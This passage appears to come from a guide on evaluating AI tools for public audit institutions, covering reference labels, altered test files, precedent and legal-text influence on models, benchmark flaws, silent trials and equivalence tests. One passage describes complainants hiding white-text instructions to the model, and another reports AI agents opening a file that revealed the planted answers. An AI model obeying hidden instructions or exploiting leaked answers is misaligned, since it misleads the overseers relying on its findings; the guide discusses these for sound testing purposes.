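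Auditors can miss irregularities even when a lottery decides where they go. In an invented example, auditors check 200 randomly chosen payments and find that 24, or 12%, are irregular. The margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. If the auditors catch only 60% of irregularities and raise no false alarms, the true rate is 20%, well outside that margin.

Detection also varies. One state's team may be more thorough than another's, and a good accountant may make a mayor look more honest. The length of a report, which counts towards Muço's index, could reflect the auditors' thoroughness as well as the amount of corruption.

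The PCAOB picks some audits at random but then reads mainly the parts it considers risky, so the selection is only partly random. In 2023 it found serious deficiencies in nine of the 42 Deloitte audits it had chosen for their risk, and in three of the 14 it had chosen at random or for a special topic, which is 21% in both groups. These numbers are too small to show that choosing by risk does not work, but they suggest that a tester should not assume the cases nobody suspected are sound.

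The US Internal Revenue Service uses the random tax audits described in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Examiners miss some income, especially cash that no employer or bank has reported, so the agency adds an estimate of what they missed. It uses differences between examiners, since those who regularly find less than others on similar returns are probably missing something. This comparison cannot detect income that every examiner misses, such as money in a well-hidden foreign account.

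Even a national total for fraud is hard to estimate precisely. *U.S. GAO's Fraud Estimates* (Donovan, Dunahoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempt by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US national audit office, to estimate fraud across the federal government. The GAO's estimate was between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, or 3% to 7% of spending. A tester cannot use an estimate of this kind to identify which payments were fraudulent.

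### Making better reference labels

An institution can check its archive by having auditors decide a random sample of closed cases again, including cases with no recorded irregularity and no appeal. These auditors should come from a different unit than the original ones, since people who work together tend to agree, and they should not see the old decision or the tool's output.

The information reviewers are given determines which mistakes they can find. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked 400 pairs of rule-based cases, each consisting of two versions of a case that differed in a piece of evidence. They worked independently before any discussion and did not see the expected answer or the models' judgements. The change to the evidence followed the instructions in 97.25% of the pairs. But the reviewers were given the original decisions and told to take them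 as correct, so this procedure could not have found errors in them.

A tester can also use two blind readings to estimate the accuracy of the labels, which is needed to correct a tool's score. If two equally accurate auditors agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, each is right in about 90% of cases. If they tend to make the same errors, 90% is an overestimate.

If a panel's three readers are each right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 97%. Now suppose that in 5% of cases all readers are wrong because the file is misleading, for example because it contains a convincing forgery. If each reader is still right in 90% of all cases and their other errors are independent, the majority is right in only 94%, and no panel, however large, would reach 95%. As a panel approaches that limit, money is better spent on new evidence,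 such as the supplier's own records, than on more readers.

Panel members should write down their answers before discussing them. In an experiment on whether a company was likely to stay in business, groups of auditors agreed with each other more than individual auditors did, but they also reached more cautious conclusions. Discussion can therefore change the answers as well as make them more consistent, and nobody can detect the change without a record of the earlier answers.

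Final labels can hide how often reviewers disagreed and how they settled their disputes. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, a 2026 study of public rankings of AI agents, two researchers each made 117 judgements separately and agreed on 90 of them (77%). One of the two then proposed an answer for each of the 27 disputes, and the other accepted 26 of the proposals. The final labels alone don't show this, but the researchers also kept their original answers, so anyone can check.

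**Keeping disagreement on the record.** Averaging answers across different groups can also lose information. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an AI system's ratings with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. Across the set-ups tested, the correlation with the experts' average rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while the correlation with the crowdworkers' average never went above 0.053. Someone with only the crowdworkers' ratings would have concluded that the system had hardly improved. An audit court also has distinct groups, its auditors and its judges, and should store their answers and reasons separately.

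If two of three auditors found an irregularity in a case, a tool that reports one agrees with two of them and disagrees with the third. A tester can then compare the tool's average agreement with the auditors to their agreement with each other. If the auditors match each other in 80% of cases and the tool matches them in 78%, the tool is about as close to them as they are to one another, though the tool and the auditors may all be wrong about the same cases.

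These checks are expensive. The NAO pays the FRC £330,000 a year, or about £47,000 for each of the seven inspections if the fee covers nothing else. Gareth Davies, who heads the NAO, described the inspections as "full audits in their own right, essentially". For the Brazilian audit court, INACIA's developers estimated 30 hours and $1,750 per case, so two fresh readings of 100 complaints would take 6,000 hours and cost about $350,000. Re-reading only as far as the auditors' first note would cost less, and the institution could use the new labels to test every later tool, as long as it kept them from the tools' developers.

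## Experiments with altered cases and known answers

Auditors who re-read an unaltered closed case may all miss the same forged invoice, but a tester who adds a forged invoice to the file knows the right answer. Testers can also change one fact in a real file to see whether it affects the tool's answer, which they can't learn from the original file alone. If the tool clears an official in one version and accuses her in the other, and only a date differs between them, the date caused the change, unless the tool's answers vary even when the file stays the same.

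### Changing the outcomes of past cases

INACIA and similar tools look up past cases before they propose a decision. Each past case includes both facts and an outcome, so an archive can't show which of the two influenced the tool. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the facts and outcomes separately. They used refund, warranty and claim requests rather than audits, but the model similarly read written rules, the facts of a new case and a few old decisions.

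The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax agency's rules for waiving penalties, and wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their main model, approved in one to three of four attempts. For each of these close calls, they wrote six versions with a few details changed, so that three deserved approval under the policy and three deserved denial.

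In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in an Airbnb flat ran out after about ten minutes. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six attempts. When the researchers added three near-copies that deserved denial and were marked "deny", it approved the request in none of six attempts. When they changed only those three marks to "approve", it approved the request in all six.

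These are DeepSeek's approval rates across all 65 requests:

| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases deserved approval | Past cases deserved denial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 percentage points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. Approvals rose under all nine policies.

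The middle row is more surprising. When DeepSeek was shown past cases without their decisions, its approval rate was about 24 points lower if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. In the hot-water example, the deserving guests had no hot water at all, no running water or a cancelled stay, and DeepSeek then called the ten-minute limit a minor inconvenience. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn from strong cases what the new case lacks, or that strong cases may simply raise its standard, but their data do not show which explanation is right.

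Instructions only partly reduced the effect of the recorded decisions. The effect fell from 39.0 points to 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the case, and to 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with six Claude and GPT models. The recorded decisions also swayed Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The researchers detected no pull towards the recorded decisions in the largest model from each company, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and with a second set of near-copies Sol moved 7.9 points away from them. An average near zero can include shifts in opposite directions. In that second set, "approve" marks raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20. The facts of past cases affected all six models. Without recorded decisions, approvals were 13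 to 41 points lower with deserving past cases than with undeserving ones.

In a further test, a keyword search chose the past cases from a store of 780. Reversing every stored decision moved DeepSeek's approvals 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions, but had no detectable effect in that direction on Opus or Sol. Showing past cases with correct decisions, rather than no past cases, lowered agreement with human annotators by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 for Sol. This result rests on 39 requests. The policies also rarely settled the answer, so lower agreement may not mean worse decisions. Still, an institution should compare its tool's output with and without precedents, even if the model is strong and the precedents are correct.

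The effects would probably be smaller in ordinary casework, because the researchers chose requests on which DeepSeek's answers varied, and most complaints in an audit archive have no near-copy. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell to 6.3 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Some audit cases do repeat, however. For example, the Brazilian roads department put a disputed clause into a second tender.

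### Changing the law the model reads

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues altered legal texts instead of past decisions. They generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, such as whether the first repeals the second or extends its validity. Guessing would get 25% of them right. Models answered from memory, then with the correct texts, and then with texts in which another model had changed dates, exceptions or the relationship between the laws.

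| Model | From memory | Correct texts | Altered texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |

When given the altered texts, models abandoned many answers they had got right from memory. Altering a fifth of the text lowered GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy to about 36%.

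Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist false authority less, and that this weakness is worst in law. Their figures give limited support to either claim. The larger Qwen model resisted slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models did about equally well. Four of the seven models did even worse on medical questions with altered texts than on the legal ones.

It is also debatable whether the models made a mistake. The prompt allowed them to disregard misleading material, but an audit tool is supposed to follow the statute it is given, and an auditor given the same doctored page might well do the same. In practice, if the legal database holds an outdated version of a law, a tool will probably apply that version, even if the model would have answered correctly without it.

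### An exam for procurement judges, marked twice

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public tenders, take a multiple-choice test and write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a smaller Polish model, on both parts. The models had the same time limits as people and answered questions the researchers had not seen. The official jury marked the judgments out of 100. GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria taken from the examiners' documents and the correct legal analysis.

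| Model that wrote the judgment | Jury's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three judgments failed with the jury and would have passed comfortably with GPT-4o. The largest gap was in the use of legal provisions. The jury found that legal analysis was missing, articles were misapplied and some cited articles did not exist, and it gave every judgment 0 out of 30. GPT-4o gave each of them 28. GPT-4o also barely distinguished Bielik's judgment, which the jury found unintelligible, from the other two.

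Three judgments on one case can't show how often models misgrade legal work, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The jury may have known that it was marking machine-written texts, since the models took the exam after the human candidates. But that knowledge is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. The result is a reason to be wary of scores like INACIA's, which GPT-4 assigned.

Testers can also check a model grader by taking a good draft, replacing a correct article number with an invented one, and reversing one conclusion without changing its reasons. If the grader gives the altered draft almost the same marks as the original, its marks reflect the style.

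For the multiple-choice test, Karp and colleagues used 249 questions from earlier exams to compare several ways of supplying GPT-4.1 with legal texts. The best method raised the model's score from 77.9% to 88.4%, so they used it in the real exam, where the model scored 74%, compared with 72% without any texts. The benefit of the texts had fallen from 10.5 points to 2, or one question out of 50. The new exam was probably harder, but that doesn't explain the smaller benefit. Some of the earlier gain may have come from choosing the method that happened to suit the old questions.

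### Errors planted in accounts

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) planted errors in the accounts of 43 large American companies, changing one figure at a time by 0.5% to 20%. The main test had 62 altered sets of accounts and 43 clean ones. Of the 14 models with complete runs, nine flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts as wrong.

Seven of those models flagged every account, including the clean ones, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only accounts with errors. With the clean accounts included, they had perfect recall and an F1 score of 74.3%, higher than the 68.1% of a simple checking program that found about half of the errors and raised no false alarms.

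The test itself caused some of the false alarms, because Panda had left some lines out of the accounts and the prompt asked models to check whether the lines added up. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added the visible current assets to $18.2 billion and reported an error because the stated total was $35.0 billion. An auditor would have asked for the missing lines instead. Panda found that 39 of that model's 41 false alarms came from correct arithmetic on incomplete accounts.

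Another flaw made the test too easy. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors without a false alarm, but some of the altered figures stood out because of their format. One was 534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered figures, the model found 79% of the errors.

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, report a worse leak in their own work. They generated a year of books and tax filings for invented Brazilian companies, planted defects in them, and compared AI agents with a program of fixed rules. In the first version, the agents could open a file that revealed the types of planted defect, and they had done so in most of the runs the authors inspected. In a later version, the set of scanned documents could be a clue to whether a company had a defect. When the authors removed that clue, two apparent advantages of models that read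 the scans as images did not recur, and the authors withdrew those claims.

The paper's scoring method suits audits well. A program rather than a model checks each finding against the planted defect. A missed defect costs the fine or tax at stake, in some cases multiplied by the chance that the tax authority notices, and a false alarm costs R$250 of staff time. In one test on 60 companies, adding an agent to the rules produced nine more correct findings and 123 more false alarms. By the paper's calculation, the agent saved money on average only if a false alarm cost less than about R$581, and even at R$250 it raised costs for most companies.

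After Theodoro and Theodoro reworded the defects, the agent did better than the rules by R$7,514 per company on average. When they looked at each type of defect separately, they found that this lead came from delivery stamps with the month written as a word, a format the rules could not read. The agent found all 15 of those defects and the rules found none. On the three types whose wording had really changed, the agent found only 20 of 45 defects. Without the stamps, there was no clear difference between the agent and the rules, so the result does not show that the agent understood meaning that the rules missed.

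Real fraud is harder to test because the tester has to rely on someone else's finding. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used 294 passages from filings of companies in US enforcement cases. The best model recognised 24.5% of the passages as misleading, and GPT-5.5 recognised 4.1%. In Panda's test, GPT-5.5 flagged every set of accounts, clean or not. The tasks are different, but these results suggest that how often a model raises an alarm depends heavily on the question and material it is given.

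The models may also have scored low because they saw only the passages, while the annotators had the enforcement record when they labelled them. Some passages may look honest to anyone without that record. Liu and colleagues included no honest passages, so a tool that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%. In another of their tasks, every explanation by a company's management was misleading, and five of the eight models scored 100%.

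An auditor also has to explain why something is wrong. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models found errors in accounts effectively when they also had historical data, but struggled to explain the errors and relate them to accounting standards. A test that counts only what a model flags would not reveal that weakness.

### Running the same file again

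Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a single run may be misleading. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on filling in 45 audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their checks, for six invented companies. Each model attempted each workpaper eight times. A workpaper passed only if it met every applicable point on a checklist of about ten.

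The best model passed 69.17% of its attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 workpapers (44.44%). If every attempt had an independent 69% chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight on only about 5% of workpapers. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain workpapers. On the other 25, the model passed about 45% of its attempts, so a pass on one attempt would have been a poor guide to the result of the next.

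If a question has only one correct answer, a tool whose answer changes between runs must be wrong in at least one of them. Such changes can also be unfair, since two firms with identical complaints could receive different proposals. A tool that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong, just as a consistent auditor can.

A few runs may not be enough to detect this. Yao and colleagues selected 65 requests as close calls based on four attempts at each. When they ran DeepSeek 34 more times on each request, only 24 still had approval rates between 25% and 75%.

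Differences between tools are also hard to interpret unless each test is repeated. In ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* (2025), a staff member at the British accountants' institute gave three chatbots the accounts of an invented luxury retailer. The chatbots gave different answers about its risks and about materiality, the size of error that would matter to a reader of the accounts. Claude based its threshold on profit and Copilot on revenue. The article reports only one answer from each chatbot, so some of the differences may have been due to chance.

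### Altering one fact in a closed file

An audit institution can combine these methods on its own files. Suppose the Brazilian audit court wants to know whether a tool can correctly apply the right to be heard. In the guard auction, the official rejected TBI's bid without reading its counter-arguments, and the auditors' first note did not resolve that suspicion. A tester takes the papers filed before the note and rewrites the official's decision so that it answers each counter-argument. The complaint can still allege that she ignored them, since real complaints sometimes make claims that the file disproves.

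Before running the tool, the tester writes down that the suspicion about the counter-arguments should disappear and that the other two, about the absurd bid and the missing documents, should remain. Another auditor then reads the altered file, without knowing what the tester changed, and confirms that it supports the intended answer. The tester also looks for traces of the edit, such as a different font, a new file date or a page that contradicts the rewritten one.

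A third version of the file changes something irrelevant, such as the firm's name. The tool then reads each version 20 times, in separate sessions and in mixed order. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the file | Runs that report ignored counter-arguments |
|---|---:|
| Original | 17 of 20 |
| Official answered the counter-arguments | 4 of 20 |
| Firm's name changed | 16 of 20 |

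Altering the relevant fact changed the result by 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points. Altering the irrelevant fact changed the result by only one run, which is probably chance. So the tool responds to the relevant fact. But in four runs it accused an official whose file clears her, and averaging over all three versions of the case would hide those errors.

Suppose instead that the tool reported the problem in 17 runs of the original version and 17 of the altered one. It may have repeated the complaint without checking the decision, or failed to find the decision among the attachments. The published case may also have been in the model's training data. The tester can tell these explanations apart by giving the tool only the decision, or by inventing new names and amounts for the whole file.

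Sixty runs on one file at INACIA's initial price of $10 per run would cost $600, about a third of the estimated cost of one human reading, but the results would apply only to that file. To learn about complaints in general, the tester needs perhaps 30 different files, each with its own altered version. Five runs on each of them would be more informative than 150 runs on one file. The tester should calculate the margin of error from the number of files, not the number of runs.

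The same set-up can measure how much precedents influence the tool's output, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. The tester runs the file without past cases, with real past cases, and with the same cases but reversed outcomes. This test requires a separate copy of the database, because a false precedent in the live one could affect a real case.

### Where constructed cases are too easy

Invented files tend to be tidier than real ones. Candidates in the written part of the Polish exam received a precise description of the facts with most irrelevant detail left out, whereas judges have to find the facts in a pile of documents. Huang and colleagues limited common errors and ambiguities in the documents they generated, and their workpaper templates specified which checks the models should perform, although deciding what to check is a large part of the work in a real audit.

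Testers also plant the errors they can think of. For ICAEW's test, Copilot generated the retailer and its warning signs. One sign was that the last month of the year brought in 10% of annual sales, compared with 8.3% in an average month, which the company attributed to Christmas shopping. A real fraudster would try to avoid a clue as obvious as a sudden jump in sales, and might know which checks the auditors usually make.

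The share of cases with errors is usually unrealistic as well. In Panda's main test, 59% of the sets of accounts contained an error. Claude Sonnet 4 raised no false alarms on 43 clean sets, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 8%. At that rate, if the model found 79% of errors and 20 in every 1,000 real sets of accounts contained one, it would find about 16 errors and raise about 80 false alarms per 1,000 sets, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

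Test sets based on real cases can contain too few examples of rare problems. Karp and colleagues tested how well models apply the formal rules for appeals, using 101 cases based on the Polish chamber's decisions. GPT-4.1 got 98.1% of dates, fees and similar details right. But only 4% of the appeals were late, so only about four cases tested whether a model would notice a missed deadline. Moving the filing date past the deadline in 50 other cases would be a simple way to add more.

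Ready-made tests cover little of this work. *AuditWen* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early Chinese collection of 15 audit tasks, many of them textbook questions about definitions and laws. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) compares more than 30 models for Dutch government use on qualities such as bias, factuality and cost. Its results can help an institution choose a model but not validate an audit tool. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents and found none that met all their criteria, which called for realistic public-sector tasks, connected as they are in real work, and figures on cost and fairness. Only 1.9% of the papers measured fairness. A language model did most of the sorting, and its ratings sometimes differed from the researchers', but they were more lenient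 on most of the criteria, so the review probably missed few good tests.

Planting errors in real closed files avoids much of the tidiness of invented cases, because the bad scans, missing pages and irrelevant attachments stay in. But the original file may already contain an irregularity that nobody found, so what looks like a false alarm may be a real irregularity. Someone has to check each unexpected finding before counting it against the tool.

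## Trials on open cases and reports from audit offices that use the tools

Planting errors in a closed case file can show whether a tool detects a forged invoice, but institutions buy these tools for open cases, which differ from closed ones in ways that testers can only partly reproduce.

### How open cases differ from an archive

Open files are incomplete, which a tester can imitate by removing the later papers from a closed file, but the mix of open cases is harder to reproduce. INACIA's developers tested only complaints in which the auditors had analysed urgency, and nobody knows when a complaint arrives whether it will get such an analysis. A tool in daily use also has to handle complaints that belong to another authority, that the complainant later withdraws, or whose main attachment arrives a week late.

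The tool can also distort the record that the institution later uses to judge it. Suppose 10% of building payments and 10% of travel payments are irregular. If the tool steers auditors towards building, and they check 180 building payments and 20 travel payments, they will find about 18 irregularities in building and two in travel. Anyone who compares only the number of findings will conclude that building is nine times as bad, and a tool trained on those counts would send even fewer auditors to travel. The institution can limit this effect by continuing to pick some payments at random.

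Complainants may adapt too. INACIA takes its basic facts from the first two pages of a complaint, so a lawyer who knew this would put the most alarming claims there. A complainant could also hide an instruction to the model in white text on a white page. Almost all the complaints in INACIA's test predate ChatGPT, so the complainants had no reason to write for a language model and couldn't use a chatbot to help them. Today a chatbot can write a fluent legal argument for a weak complaint, and a tool that learned to recognise weak complaints by their clumsy wording would do worse. We don't know how often complainants try any of this, but a tester can add a hidden instruction to a few old files and see whether the tool follows it.

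### How a change in the law ages a test set

Brazil's Law 8,666 of 1993 governed public procurement for almost three decades. Its replacement, Law 14,133, took effect on 1 April 2021, but agencies could keep using the old law for two more years. Just before that period ended, the government extended it to 30 December 2023. While both laws were in use, each tender notice had to state which one applied, and contracts tendered under the old law remain subject to it.

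INACIA's test cases all concern one procurement law, and it must be the old one, because the earliest cases date from 2019.

Some answers that were right under the old law are now wrong. In 2019 an agency could buy ordinary goods worth up to 17,600 reais without a tender. The new law raised the limit to 50,000 reais, with yearly adjustments. Buying furniture for 40,000 reais without a tender therefore broke the old law but would comply with the new one, and a tool that had learned from the archive might wrongly flag such a purchase today.

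The change also affects how people split purchases to stay below the limit, which both laws forbid. An official who wanted to avoid a tender for 60,000 reais of goods might once have used four invoices of 15,000, and could now use two of 30,000. A tool tuned to find clusters of invoices just under 17,600 reais would miss the two larger invoices.

The new law also changed the order of steps. Outside auctions, agencies used to check every bidder's papers before opening the prices. Now they normally compare prices first and then check only the winner's papers. A losing bidder's complaint that nobody examined a rival's papers may therefore have been valid under the old law but no longer be valid.

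A tool that searches the statutes, as INACIA does, can find the new law if someone has added it to the database. But for years afterwards, most of the precedents it finds will apply the old law, and only some of them will still hold.

Suppose a tool is right in 85% of complaints under the old law. If a new law changes the rule that decides the answer in 30% of complaints, and the tool is right in only half of those, its overall accuracy falls to 74.5% even though the tool is unchanged. Tests on archived cases would still show 85%. A tester should therefore record which law governs each test case and report results for each law separately.

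### A silent trial, step by step

A silent trial, which hides the tool's output from the people deciding the open cases, could run like this for complaints to an audit court:

1. The institution freezes the model version, the prompts and the search settings. The legal database keeps growing, as it does for the auditors, so the testers log its contents each day.
2. Before the first case, they write down the question, the scoring rule, the number of cases and the result that would count as a pass.
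3. Every complaint filed after the start date enters the trial. If the tool crashes on a bad scan, that counts as a failure to answer, because it would be one in daily use.
4. The tool runs at a fixed point, such as the morning after filing. A time-stamped copy of its output goes into a store that neither the auditors nor the developers can open.
5. The auditors work as usual. Reviewers from another unit answer the same question without seeing the auditors' answer or the tool's.
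6. When all the human answers are in, someone opens the store and compares them.

Testing a tool on open cases removes most of the leakage described earlier, because the outcome does not exist when the tool runs. However, evaluators have to wait for that outcome. The auditors' first note may take weeks, a ruling months and an appeal longer still. If the supplier withdraws the model in the meantime, the results will apply to a product that is no longer available.

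Keeping the tool's outputs secret can also do harm. If the tool flags that an agency is about to pay for goods that do not exist, withholding the flag could cost public money. The institution could let one senior auditor, who decides none of the cases, read the most serious flags and pass on those that cannot wait. The trial would then score the tool's and the auditors' answers as they stood before she intervened. An audit court should also decide in advance whether the stored outputs belong to the case file, since an accused official may ask to see them.

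A silent trial measures the tool on its own. How well auditors work with the output in front of them needs a different experiment.

### A blind test at a cancer registry

*A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes a blind test of this kind that the British Columbia Cancer Registry in Canada ran on live work. The registry uses a program with fixed rules to find the laboratory reports that belong in its database. The program flags about 127,000 reports a year, of which about 38,000 are false alarms. Specialists used to find the false alarms by reading every flagged report. The registry trained a small language model of an older type, which does only this task, to sort the reports instead.

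On test reports the developers had set aside, the model correctly classified 98% of the reportable tumours and 90% of the false alarms. The registry then put the model into use and audited it. Specialists and the model each classified a random sample of flagged reports, and the specialists' screen did not show whether software had already classified a report. In this sample, the model correctly classified only 85% of the reportable tumours and 70% of the false alarms. With roughly 89,000 reportable tumours among the flagged reports each year, it would wrongly discard about 13,000, compared with the roughly 1,800 implied by the earlier test.

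The earlier test did not reveal the problem because it had the same flaw as the training data. The developers had deliberately collected many examples of rare false alarms and drew the test reports from that collection. They had also tuned the model's cut-off values on it, and those values did not suit the real mix of reports. An audit institution that fills its test set with its most instructive cases would take the same risk.

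The registry selected new training reports at random and replaced the model with a simpler pair of models. In a test on 30,400 reports from three years, the pair correctly classified 98% of reportable tumours and 92% of false alarms. Gondara and colleagues report that a second blind audit of live work gave matching results.

They designed the audit as an equivalence test, which assumes that the tool and the specialists differ by at least a set margin unless the data rule that out. An ordinary statistical test assumes no difference until the data show one, so a tool can pass simply because the sample was small. The registry set the margin at two percentage points, and the model passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay within two points of zero.

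The number of reports needed, *N*, depends on the margin δ and on the specialists' expected accuracy *p*:

*N* = 2 × ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) ÷ δ)² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. The first sets the risk of passing a tool that is too different, and the second sets the risk of failing one that is as good as the specialists. The registry used 1.96 for both. With *p* = 0.98 and δ = 0.02, the result is 2 × 196² × 0.98 × 0.02, or 1,506 reports.

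The design has a gap because it compared the tool with specialists whose own answers set the standard for accuracy. If their answers are correct by definition, their accuracy is 100%. The 98% figure came from an earlier estimate, and the paper does not explain how the audit measured the specialists' errors. The specialists also had only one minute per report.

The models' pass in the second audit is also hard to interpret. If they were right about 92% of false alarms in live work, they were within two points of the specialists only if the specialists also misjudge at least 6% of false alarms. Equivalence is more plausible for the reportable tumours. The sample also included only reports that the rule-based program had flagged, so the audit could not find tumours that the program had missed.

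### An equivalence test for complaints

Suppose Brazil's audit court wants a tool to determine whether an agency has already signed the contract that a complaint is about. INACIA's first urgency rule depends on this fact. To avoid the registry's problem, a separate panel with access to the agency's contract records decides the correct answer in each case without seeing the auditor's or the tool's answer. The testers then score the auditor and the tool against the panel's answers.

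The registry's formula gives the number of complaints needed:

| Auditors' expected accuracy | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 10 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 98% | 1,506 | 241 | 61 |
| 95% | 3,650 | 584 | 146 |
| 90% | 6,915 | 1,107 | 277 |

If auditors are right 95% of the time, the test needs 584 complaints for a five-point margin, or about three and a half months' worth at 2,000 a year. A two-point margin takes almost two years, by which time the model and perhaps the law will have changed. The formula assumes that the tool and the auditors make mistakes independently. If they tend to make mistakes on the same complaints, a smaller sample is enough.

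The court has to choose the margin itself, because statistics cannot determine it. At 2,000 complaints a year, a tool five percentage points less accurate than the auditors would make 100 more mistakes a year than they do. Whether the court can accept that depends on how serious the mistakes are and how often someone would catch them. The court should set the margin before it sees any results, because a six-point margin will look reasonable once a tool has narrowly missed a five-point one.

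High overall accuracy can also hide failures in rarer cases. If agencies have signed the contract in 20% of complaints, applying the five-point margin to those complaints alone requires 584 of them, which means collecting about 2,920 in total.

With a five-point margin, a strict equivalence test fails a tool even if it is six points better than the auditors. A court that only wants to rule out a worse tool can use a one-sided non-inferiority test. With the same margin, this test needs 299 complaints to have an 80% chance of passing a tool that equals the auditors, if the auditors are right 95% of the time.

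### What audit offices say about real use

Audit offices have begun to describe how they use these tools. Their figures on use and time saved are a poor guide to accuracy, because an auditor who accepts a wrong draft in two minutes saves more time than one who spends an hour correcting it.

**Energy subsidies in the Netherlands.** Dutch law requires about 107,500 larger energy users to take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The country's audit office wanted to know whether the government was subsidising measures that businesses already had to take. In *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit*, Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026) write that they "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map the overlap.

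The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?* (2026) covers 17 schemes and finds definite overlap in four and possible overlap in four more. The auditors could estimate the money involved only for the four with definite overlap. The Court's *Very limited overlap between energy saving obligation and financial incentives* (2026) reports that the overlap in 2023 was between €9.6 million and €51.4 million, out of €1.1 billion.

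The upper figure includes all support for measures on the official compulsory list. The lower figure includes only support for locations that the auditors knew the law covered, because the business had filed a required report. Only 44% of businesses had filed one in 2023, so the lower figure may be too low. It may also be too high, because some businesses had exemptions that the ministry could not see, so the "minimum" is not a true minimum. The upper figure covers only four of the 17 schemes, so it is not a "maximum" for all of them.

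This range comes from missing information about businesses and measures, and it would be just as wide if the AI had made no mistakes. The annex that explains the audit's method does not mention AI. To measure the AI's errors, people would have to match a sample of subsidised measures to the official list without seeing the AI's answers, and give more weight to errors that involve more money. They would also be unable to match some measures. For example, sports clubs could get a subsidy for insulation, which is compulsory for cavity walls but not for floors, and the records do not show which they insulated.

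The Dutch cabinet (2026) accepted the audit's conclusions and put the overlap at about €50 million out of €1.2 billion. That is weak evidence that the AI worked well, because the Netherlands Court of Audit found that ministers did not know how large the overlap was, so they could hardly have checked the estimate against their own figures.

An AI agent plans a task and carries out the steps with other software. In *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026) of the Swiss Federal Audit Office describe how such agents could use the programs that auditors already run by hand. An auditor might ask for suspicious bookkeeping entries, and the agent would extract the entries, search them for anomalies and rank the results. Willig and Schreyer call the office's own trials "early experiments".

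They suggest giving an agent one program at first, such as a document search, and adding others as the auditors gain experience. A log records each program the agent runs, and the auditor remains responsible for the conclusions. The log would let a tester find the step where an error arose.

A diagram in the article uses illustrative numbers, not results, to show an agent narrowing 15,420 entries to 127 anomalies and then to 23 high-risk cases. Reviewing the 23 cases would show how many were real problems, but a tester would also have to sample the 15,293 entries the agent passed over to estimate how many problems it missed. Even if 300 random ones were all sound, the 3/*n* rule implies that up to about 150 of the rest could still be irregular, which is more than the 127 the agent flagged.

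In *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (2026), Willig and Schreyer also cite an estimate by the four largest accounting firms that agents will contribute 20% to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. The firms have a commercial interest in this forecast.

**Copilot in Sweden.** The Swedish National Audit Office gave all its staff Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, and used it most in performance audits. In *From Mystery to Practice*, Auditor General Gellerbrant Hagberg (2026) writes that the office chose existing secure tools, practical learning and experiments in daily work. After six months, she considers the change mainly one of employees' mindset.

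Letting auditors experiment freely is a good way to discover uses for the tools, but it makes accuracy hard to measure because everyone asks different questions about different material. An office that works this way could save every tenth answer and have a colleague compare its factual claims with the sources. This would work even in performance audits, because good teams should agree on what a document contains, whatever they conclude from it.

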